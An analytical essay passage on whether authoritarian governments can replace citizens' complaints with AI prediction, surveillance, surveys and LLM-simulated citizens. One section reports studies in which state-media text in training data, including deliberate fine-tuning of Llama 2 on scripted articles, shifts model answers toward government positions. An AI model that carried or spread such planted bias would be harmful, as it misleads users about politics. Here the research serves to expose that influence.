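Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that prediction would disappoint a ruler even if his software were very accurate. Software that estimates risk needs a threshold, a score above which it labels a person or message as dangerous. A ruler who lowers the threshold to miss fewer opponents also accuses more innocent people, who may turn against the government.

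Their example is a system that is 99 per cent accurate and looks for one threat among every 10,000 people. In a city of one million there are 100 real threats, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 residents, which is 9,999 people. Fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags is a real threat. The table adds two higher thresholds, with invented error rates:

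| Threshold | Real threats flagged | Real threats missed | Innocent people flagged | Real threats as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| High | 40 | 60 | 100 | 29% |

Investigating everyone the system flags at the lowest threshold would take police about 20,000 hours, at two hours per person. People also learn which words, routes and contacts attract attention and avoid them, so the software becomes less accurate. Local officials may hide alerts when their superiors want to hear that a district is stable, and exaggerate them when they want vigilance.

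Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would accuse about one innocent resident of the city. A second test, also 99 per cent accurate, would reduce the list from 10,098 people to about 198, half of them real threats, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But two programs trained on the same cautious posts would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second test would need a different source of evidence.

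Prediction also produces a much smaller share of false alarms when a government looks for its own mistakes than when it looks for dissidents, because mistakes are usually far more common. In the benefits office that gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a test that is 99 per cent accurate would flag 198 of the mistakes and only eight correct decisions. The office would have to train the test on decisions it knew to be wrong, and it would probably learn of many of these from complaints and appeals. If claimants were too frightened to appeal, the office would have few examples of the mistakes that affected them. Inspectors could supply better examples by reopening cases at random.

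### Zero-covid and the White Paper protests

China's health codes controlled almost everyone by using thresholds to reduce a complicated medical question to three colours. A red code could confine a healthy person to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, local officials reportedly turned the codes of rural bank customers in Henan red to stop them from travelling to protest after a corruption scandal had put their savings at risk. A red code therefore no longer distinguished people who might spread the virus from people with a grievance.

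In October 2022, banners attacking China's "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. The next month, crowds in several cities protested against lockdowns, and some also made political demands. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the protests their name and left censors no forbidden words to search for. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes how the movement grew over months despite heavy online censorship and surveillance.

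On 7 December, the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such a swing from strict control to sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

They take the episode as evidence that surveillance left China's leaders poorly informed. That is plausible, because a health code records where a person may go but not how much longer she will tolerate the restrictions. But the leaders had other warnings, including calls about lockdowns to Beijing's hotline. They may have known how angry people were and still thought lockdowns were worth it. The rules were also increasingly straining the economy and local governments, so the protests may have been only one reason for the reversal. The episode does show that detailed data on almost everyone's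 movements was not enough to prevent a national protest.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence that surveillance works comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local police bought more of it after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in contracts the next quarter.

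Places with more unrest buy more of the technology, so comparing places with and without it could wrongly suggest that cameras cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police do not control. They found that weather conditions that made unrest more likely led to less of it in prefectures whose police had already acquired more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no such effect. Police forces that bought more of the technology also hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, which suggests that they were using it.

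The unrest data come from news reports, which the government might censor. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that counts based on other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Their results fit the argument about thresholds better than they first appear to. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people whose faces are already on file, which police need to do to find or deter protesters. But they doubt that it can pick out future opponents from millions of people the police know nothing about. Even identification has limits when anger is widespread. Iran installed cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but could not prevent the huge protests of January 2026. More than 30,000 people may have died when it suppressed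 them.

A camera that identifies a protester does not record why she came. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues suggest that extreme weather may cause unrest partly because people suffer hardship and the government responds badly. If a flood ruins a village and fear of cameras keeps its residents from protesting, their hardship remains, but the government has lost one sign of it. The paper is therefore evidence that surveillance can suppress voice, but not that surveillance can replace the information voice provides.

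The study weakens one practical argument for listening to complaints, because a ruler who can prevent protests has less need to understand discontent to stay in power. But his subjects still need him to understand it if they want him to repair the failure that caused it.

### Inferring needs from behaviour

Governments can also learn from what people write for each other. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They found millions that discussed protests and strikes or made explicit allegations of corruption, and concluded that social media are an effective tool for surveillance. But the people who wrote these posts were using voice, even if they were not addressing an official. The study shows how much a government can learn by tolerating public complaint, but provides little evidence of what it could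 learn if people stopped complaining.

Language models can now read far more private messages than any security service could. This helps only while people write candidly in private, and the blocked joke on WeChat gives them good reason to stop. If they did, silence in private messages would be as ambiguous as silence at the benefits office.

Fear has less effect on behaviour that meets a basic need. A family with no grain may praise the harvest out of fear, but it cannot hide its hunger for long. Records of food purchases, deaths and school attendance could reveal a famine even where nobody dared to mention it. But the records would still have to reach the leaders without local officials changing them, and somebody would have to interpret them.

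Data on behaviour is often harder to interpret than to collect. Suppose visits to a town's clinics fall by a third. People may be healthier, a new fee may deter them, a doctor may be rude, or the police may have begun to check papers at the door. In the last case, suppression has distorted the data on behaviour as well as the complaints. A governing optimizer could test these explanations by experiment, for instance by abolishing the fee at a random half of the clinics and checking whether patients return. As such systems improve, they will probably generate more explanations and test them faster. But they can test only the explanations they have generated, and a patient who complains may mention one they missed.

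### Asking a sample of citizens

Governments can use opinion surveys to ask for the explanation. Farrell notes that authoritarian regimes quietly run polls whose results only officials may see. A random sample includes people who would never file a complaint, so it avoids the bias that made Queens look better than it was.

Suppression still affects how people answer surveys. The experiments in Russia and China could not establish how many people hide their opinions from interviewers. A government can reduce the problem by making answers deniable, as the researchers in Bangladesh did, if people trust it to keep them deniable.

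Surveys are also poor at finding failures that affect few people. Suppose a government interviews 2,000 of its 50 million adults. Most such surveys would include nobody from a district of 10,000 adults, and the chance of including any of ten people beaten by a policeman is about one in 2,500. Interviewing ten times as many people would raise that chance only to one in 250. Even if a victim takes part, the survey may miss the beating unless it asks about the police.

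### Simulated citizens

If interviews are slow and expensive, a government might use a language model to predict how its citizens would answer. Researchers give the model a survey question and either a description of a person, such as her age, education and home town, or a record of what she has said before. This method could simulate a million residents' answers about a new bus route overnight.

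For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build a simulation of each person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a woman repeated 80 per cent of her answers, her simulation would get about 68 per cent of them right.

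A 2025 study by a team at Columbia University, including Olivier Toubia, was less encouraging. It compared Americans' answers with those of simulations built from extensive data about them, across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The simulations' answers also varied less than people's, and were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate. A government that relied on such simulations would have the poorest understanding of many of the same people who were slowest to report a fallen tree in New York.

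Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests. But both teams began with real people who had answered questions at length in a country where they had little to fear. If frightened people gave cautious answers in the interviews, an accurate simulation would reproduce their caution. It could extrapolate from a small amount of honest evidence, but it could not reveal what people left unsaid.

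Adding more simulated citizens does not solve this, because they share the errors of the model that produces them. Suppose 60 per cent of citizens support a policy, but the model overstates support by 15 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 simulated citizens would put support at about 75 per cent, with a margin of error of almost three points. A million would give about the same estimate with a margin of less than a tenth of a point, so an official who relied on the margin would be far more confident in the wrong figure.

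### State media in training data

Governments may already have influenced the models that would do the simulating. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) warned about this, observing that Baidu Baike, China's government-backed alternative to Wikipedia, had over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained software on each encyclopedia to learn which words tend to occur in similar contexts. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action than the software trained on Wikipedia did.

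Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the influence of Chinese state media into modern chatbots. They took 530,694 newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models. Over 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64 per cent of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the subject. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in.

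Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, a small model that anyone can download. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese news reports about the same topics and from the same dates had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the one trained on scripted news answered that it was not and referred to the "people's democracy".

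Companies do not disclose the training data of their commercial models, but several of these models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that the data included those phrases. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of a language. Models described the government more favourably in the local language where the state controlled the media more tightly.

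The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China without the state's influence. The experiment with Llama 2 makes that influence more credible, because the researchers chose the text the model was trained on. Waight and Yang report in *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that the findings held when they repeated several of the tests on the newest models available at publication.

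These studies give an official in Beijing reason to distrust a survey of simulated citizens. If she asked a model in Chinese what residents of Guizhou thought of the Party, its answer might partly repeat articles that her own government had written. Asking in English might reduce the bias, but English-language text contains much less about daily life in Guizhou. None of the studies tested simulated citizens, so they do not establish how much propaganda would bias such a survey.

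Restrictions that developers add after the main training may distort the answers further. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how authoritarian control of information reappears in these restrictions. It argues that authoritarian governments most fear information that helps people act together, much as King and colleagues argued about China's censors. A model that declined to discuss protests could still simulate a resident's opinion of bus fares, but it would be little help in predicting whether she and her neighbours were about to march.

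## Whether citizens' interests can be known before they are voiced

Sensors, surveys and simulated citizens can replace complaint only if people's interests exist before anyone voices them. They do, according to what we might call the reporting view of voice. A resident who complains passes on something she already needs or wants. If fear keeps her quiet, her interest remains, and a ruler could in principle find it by other means. According to the formative view, people partly work out their interests by complaining, arguing and listening to others. If a ruler silences them, some of their interests don't form, and even a perfect instrument can't measure those.

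The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* fits the reporting view. Hayek argued that no single mind can have all the knowledge a society needs, partly because only individuals know how much their ends matter to them. He thought people passed this knowledge on mainly through prices. A family that buys less meat when the price rises reveals something about its priorities without discussing them with anyone. If a machine could collect such knowledge directly, his objection to central planning would be much weaker.

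*The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* similarly distinguishes the deliberative conception of democracy from the aggregative one. Both need a way to add up votes, because a large public seldom reaches a consensus. But only the deliberative conception justifies decisions partly by how public discussion changes people's preferences and beliefs.

### When nobody yet knows what to ask for

Hirschman's 1974 example of nurseries, where parents and providers were both still learning what good care was, also supports the formative view. He borrowed a contrast from the economists Richard Nelson and Michael Krashinsky: people who buy oranges know whether they like them sweet and juicy, but parents had no clear standards for judging a nursery. Demand for day care had arisen before anyone knew how to satisfy it, so the main task was to educate the producer.

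He saw the same ignorance in medicine. A patient who dislikes how a dentist did a routine filling can go to another dentist. Someone with a vague complaint about her physical or mental health will probably do better to stay with her doctor and help him find out what is wrong. Doubts can also arise after years of acceptance, as they did about cars and the insecticide DDT. Even a perfect survey of farmers taken before those doubts arose might have recorded only satisfaction with DDT.

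Researchers could reduce some of this ignorance without hearing from parents, by comparing how children fare at different nurseries. But they would first have to decide whether a good nursery makes children happy, teaches them to read or keeps them safe for ten hours a day. Many parents have no settled view on this until their children have spent time at a nursery and they have talked to other parents.

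People can even lack the words for a grievance until they compare experiences. In 1974 Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she did not know how to describe what had happened and said she had left for personal reasons, and the office refused her claim. The next year she met other women who had been through something similar, and the group settled on the term "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses the case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A machine that read Wood's mind in 1974 would have found distress and a wish to get away from one man, but probably not a demand that employers forbid sexual harassment, because she and the others had not yet worked out that idea.

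### Discussion and dissent

Amartya Sen argued more broadly in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that citizens learn from one another in public discussion, and that a society needs this to form its values and even to understand its economic needs. He called this democracy's constructive role, in addition to letting people take part in politics and making rulers listen. His example was the Indian state of Kerala, where the average number of children per woman had fallen to 1.7, below China's 1.9, without compulsion. Sen gave much of the credit to political and social discussion, helped by the high literacy of Kerala's women. But literate women may also marry later or earn more, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of discussion.

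In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared three models of how democracies find good policies. The oldest is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a better than even chance of being right, and voters' errors are independent, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Voters in this model need not talk to one another, so a ruler who could read their minds would learn as much as from holding the vote.

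In another model, a varied group can solve a problem better than a group of the most able individuals because where one person gets stuck, another may see a way forward. Anderson preferred a third model, which she drew from the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey treated policies as experiments. A community discusses a problem, tries a solution and examines the results. Dissent therefore remains useful after a decision, because a measure's opponents are likely to notice consequences that its supporters missed. Elections and protests then give the community a chance to correct its mistakes.

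Anderson applied this to village groups that manage forests in South Asia, using research by the economist Bina Agarwal. Women gather much of the firewood and fodder, but the groups often kept them out of decisions, so the men lacked the women's knowledge of the forest and of the effects of restricting access to it. This is good evidence that silence can leave an institution ignorant, but it supports the reporting view equally well, since the women already knew these things. Dewey observed that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

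*Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* comes closer to the formative view. It argues that theories that judge democracy by whether it reaches the correct answer tend to treat lasting dissent as a sign that someone is mistaken. Yet people who keep arguing may come to understand an issue that neither side understood at first.

Talisse, in *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory (from Itself)*, objects to relying on Dewey because his idea of democracy depends on a whole philosophy of life, which reasonable people may reject. Talisse would instead base democracy on a theory of inquiry derived from Charles Sanders Peirce. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, describes a wider group of sceptics, including followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls who want to keep truth and politics apart. The formative view can survive both objections because it requires only that discussion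 changes what people want in ways they would endorse. Someone can accept this without sharing Dewey's philosophy or believing that political questions have true answers.

### Popper's planner

The philosopher Karl Popper was concerned with rulers who try to redesign a whole society. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his defence of democracy came largely from his views on scientific method. He thought a theory was scientific only if a test could prove it wrong, and he wanted governments to expose their policies to the same risk.

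Popper wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that power is easy to centralize but that nobody can centralize all the knowledge spread over many minds (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014). He argued that a planner who cannot find out what so many people think will try to make them more alike, and so must "control and stereotype interests and beliefs by education and propaganda". According to Popper, the planner loses more knowledge as he gains more power over minds, because this control is incompatible with free expression, especially of criticism, and so destroys his last chance of learning what people really think.

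Part of this loss comes from people hiding their thoughts, and a mind-reading machine would prevent that part. The rest would remain even if everyone were sincere. Elsewhere in the book, Popper argued that a planner who moulds people to fit his new society can no longer test whether it succeeds, since he can dismiss anyone who dislikes it as not yet fit to live in it. Suppose a ruler moves villagers into tower blocks and has schools teach that wanting a garden is selfish. If 90 per cent of residents sincerely like their flats 20 years later, he cannot tell whether the flats suit them or the lessons changed what they want.

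Popper's claim that planners must shape people's beliefs is too strong, because some planners settle for obedience and leave beliefs alone, and propaganda often fails. Schools and newspapers in democracies also shape what people want, but people there can hear from others who want something different, and may change their minds.

### A ruler who reads every preference

To separate the two views of voice, suppose a ruler has a machine that reads every citizen's present preferences perfectly. He wants to give people what they want, but he forbids all discussion of public affairs. If voice only reports interests, the ban hardly matters, because he already knows everything people could have told him.

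Suppose that 300 children in one town have a persistent cough. Each mother thinks her own child is delicate and wants a better doctor. If the mothers could talk to each other, they would discover that the coughing starts whenever the wind blows from the smelter, and they would want the smelter to install filters. The ruler finds that 300 mothers want better doctors, so he builds a clinic. He could have found the pattern with a machine that read memories as well as preferences, so better data and analysis could fill this gap.

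He would also have to combine preferences that conflict. Suppose everyone in a town agrees that its night clinic should close only if too few patients use it to justify the expense and it is acceptable to send them to the next town. The residents fall into three equal groups:

| | Too few patients | Acceptable to send them elsewhere | Close the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
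| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two-thirds of residents accept each of the reasons for closing the clinic, yet two-thirds oppose closing it. Philip Pettit and Christian List have studied this "discursive dilemma", which *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* mentions as an obstacle to combining discussion with voting. The ruler can follow the majority on the reasons or on the conclusion, and he can't work out which to follow from the residents' opinions about the clinic. Discussion might resolve the conflict, for example if residents in group B heard how patients in other towns had managed, but it might also leave all three groups' opinions unchanged.

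Other citizens want little because they have never heard anyone object to conditions like theirs. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. He saw no reason to think the widows were so much healthier, and suspected that they had learned to accept their condition. The machine would detect any complaints that some widows were hiding, but if they sincerely thought their health was normal, it would find that they were content.

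The ruler still does not know what people would want if they could talk to one another. Hayek wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty*, in a passage included in *The Essential F. A. Hayek*, that there would be little case for liberty if we could know our future wants as well as our present ones. The ruler's machine cannot read future wants. Even if he ran it every night, he would learn only the current wants of people who had never debated anything.

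A ruler who bans discussion might reply that he already knows enough about his citizens' interests. Joshi argues in *The Censor's Burden* that even knowledge would not justify censorship, just as knowing something now does not justify ignoring whatever evidence arrives later. A traveller may know that her train leaves at nine, but she would be foolish to decide in advance to ignore every announcement. Similarly, the ruler may know that villagers now want a dam. If he bans discussion of it, they will not hear objections that might have changed their minds, and he will not learn whether they would have.

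### Interests that need no debate

Defenders of the reporting view can point out that people need clean water whether or not they have discussed it. Millions of people in Bangladesh drank from wells contaminated with arsenic, which they could not taste. Laboratory tests identified the poison in the 1990s, which debate among villagers would not have done. Much of what governments do meets needs of this kind, from mending streetlights to stopping police from beating people.

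Discussion can affect whether people demand clean water. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of it. They did not regard their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to press local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A ruler who tested the water could have known earlier that they needed a better supply, but would have found it harder to know whether they considered it more urgent than electricity.

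The formative view therefore applies only to some interests. It is most convincing for new services such as day care, for wrongs that people cannot yet name, and for choices between things that everyone needs.

### When argument distorts

Discussion can also leave people with worse judgments, or with opinions that reflect only the company they were in. In 2005 Cass Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade brought together small groups of residents in each of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards most groups were more extreme, even in the opinions that members gave anonymously, and people within each group disagreed less. A ruler who treated these opinions as the residents' true interests would partly have been measuring the effect of talking with like-minded neighbours.

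The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to avoid this. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them talk in mixed groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls between 1996 and 1998 to learn what kinds of power their customers wanted. The share willing to pay somewhat more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. Companies that relied on the first survey would have underestimated how many customers would pay more for it after considering the matter.

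Such changes may come more from information than from argument. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied an Australian citizens' jury that considered what to do about a rough track through a rainforest. The jurors' opinions changed mostly while they were visiting the site, reading and hearing witnesses, and much less during their formal discussions. One jury is weak evidence, but it suggests that the ruler could recover some of what he had lost by giving people good information to think about alone. But he would have to let them hear witnesses who disagreed with each other and with him, which would already relax the ban.

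### Simulating the discussion

A more capable system might try to predict what people would conclude after a discussion that never happens. It could simulate the 300 mothers, let the simulations talk to one another, and report that they now want filters on the smelter. This is harder than predicting survey answers, which simulated respondents already do with uneven accuracy, because an error about what one mother would say affects how all the others reply.

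Experiments in which AI helps people deliberate give some reason to think that citizens' interests can be known before they are voiced. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. The system drafted statements that might express common ground, predicted how each person would rank them, and revised the best one after participants criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But the researchers could establish this only because participants could read the statements and object to them.

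If no real discussion takes place, the ruler has only poor ways to check a simulation of it. He could compare it with debates from before the ban, but these become less relevant as people's circumstances change. Comparing several simulations would not expose errors they shared. He could adopt the recommended policy and see whether people like it, but that would show what people think without discussion, which he could already learn from the simulation. If he promoted the policy with propaganda, people might come to agree with the simulation even if it had been wrong.

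The simulation may also give more than one answer. Suppose the system simulates a town's debate about the night clinic 1,000 times, and the simulated residents close it in 600 runs and keep it in 400, depending on who speaks first and which stories people remember. The ruler then knows how the debate might go, but the town has not decided anything. On the reporting view, he could treat the variation as error and look for the answer that best fits residents' existing interests. On the formative view, there may be no such answer until the residents have had the debate.

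The ruler could test the simulation by allowing a few real discussions. Suppose the system predicts the outcome of 200 debates, and he picks 20 of them at random for randomly chosen citizens to hold. If its predictions are wrong for 15 per cent of debates, the chance that at least one of the 20 will expose an error is about 96 per cent. A fairly small amount of free discussion could therefore reveal a bad simulation, provided the participants were not afraid to speak and the ruler did not choose them for their views.

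The test covers only questions that somebody thought to include. In 1974 a list of workplace questions would probably not have included sexual harassment. Wood and the women she met were free to choose what to talk about.
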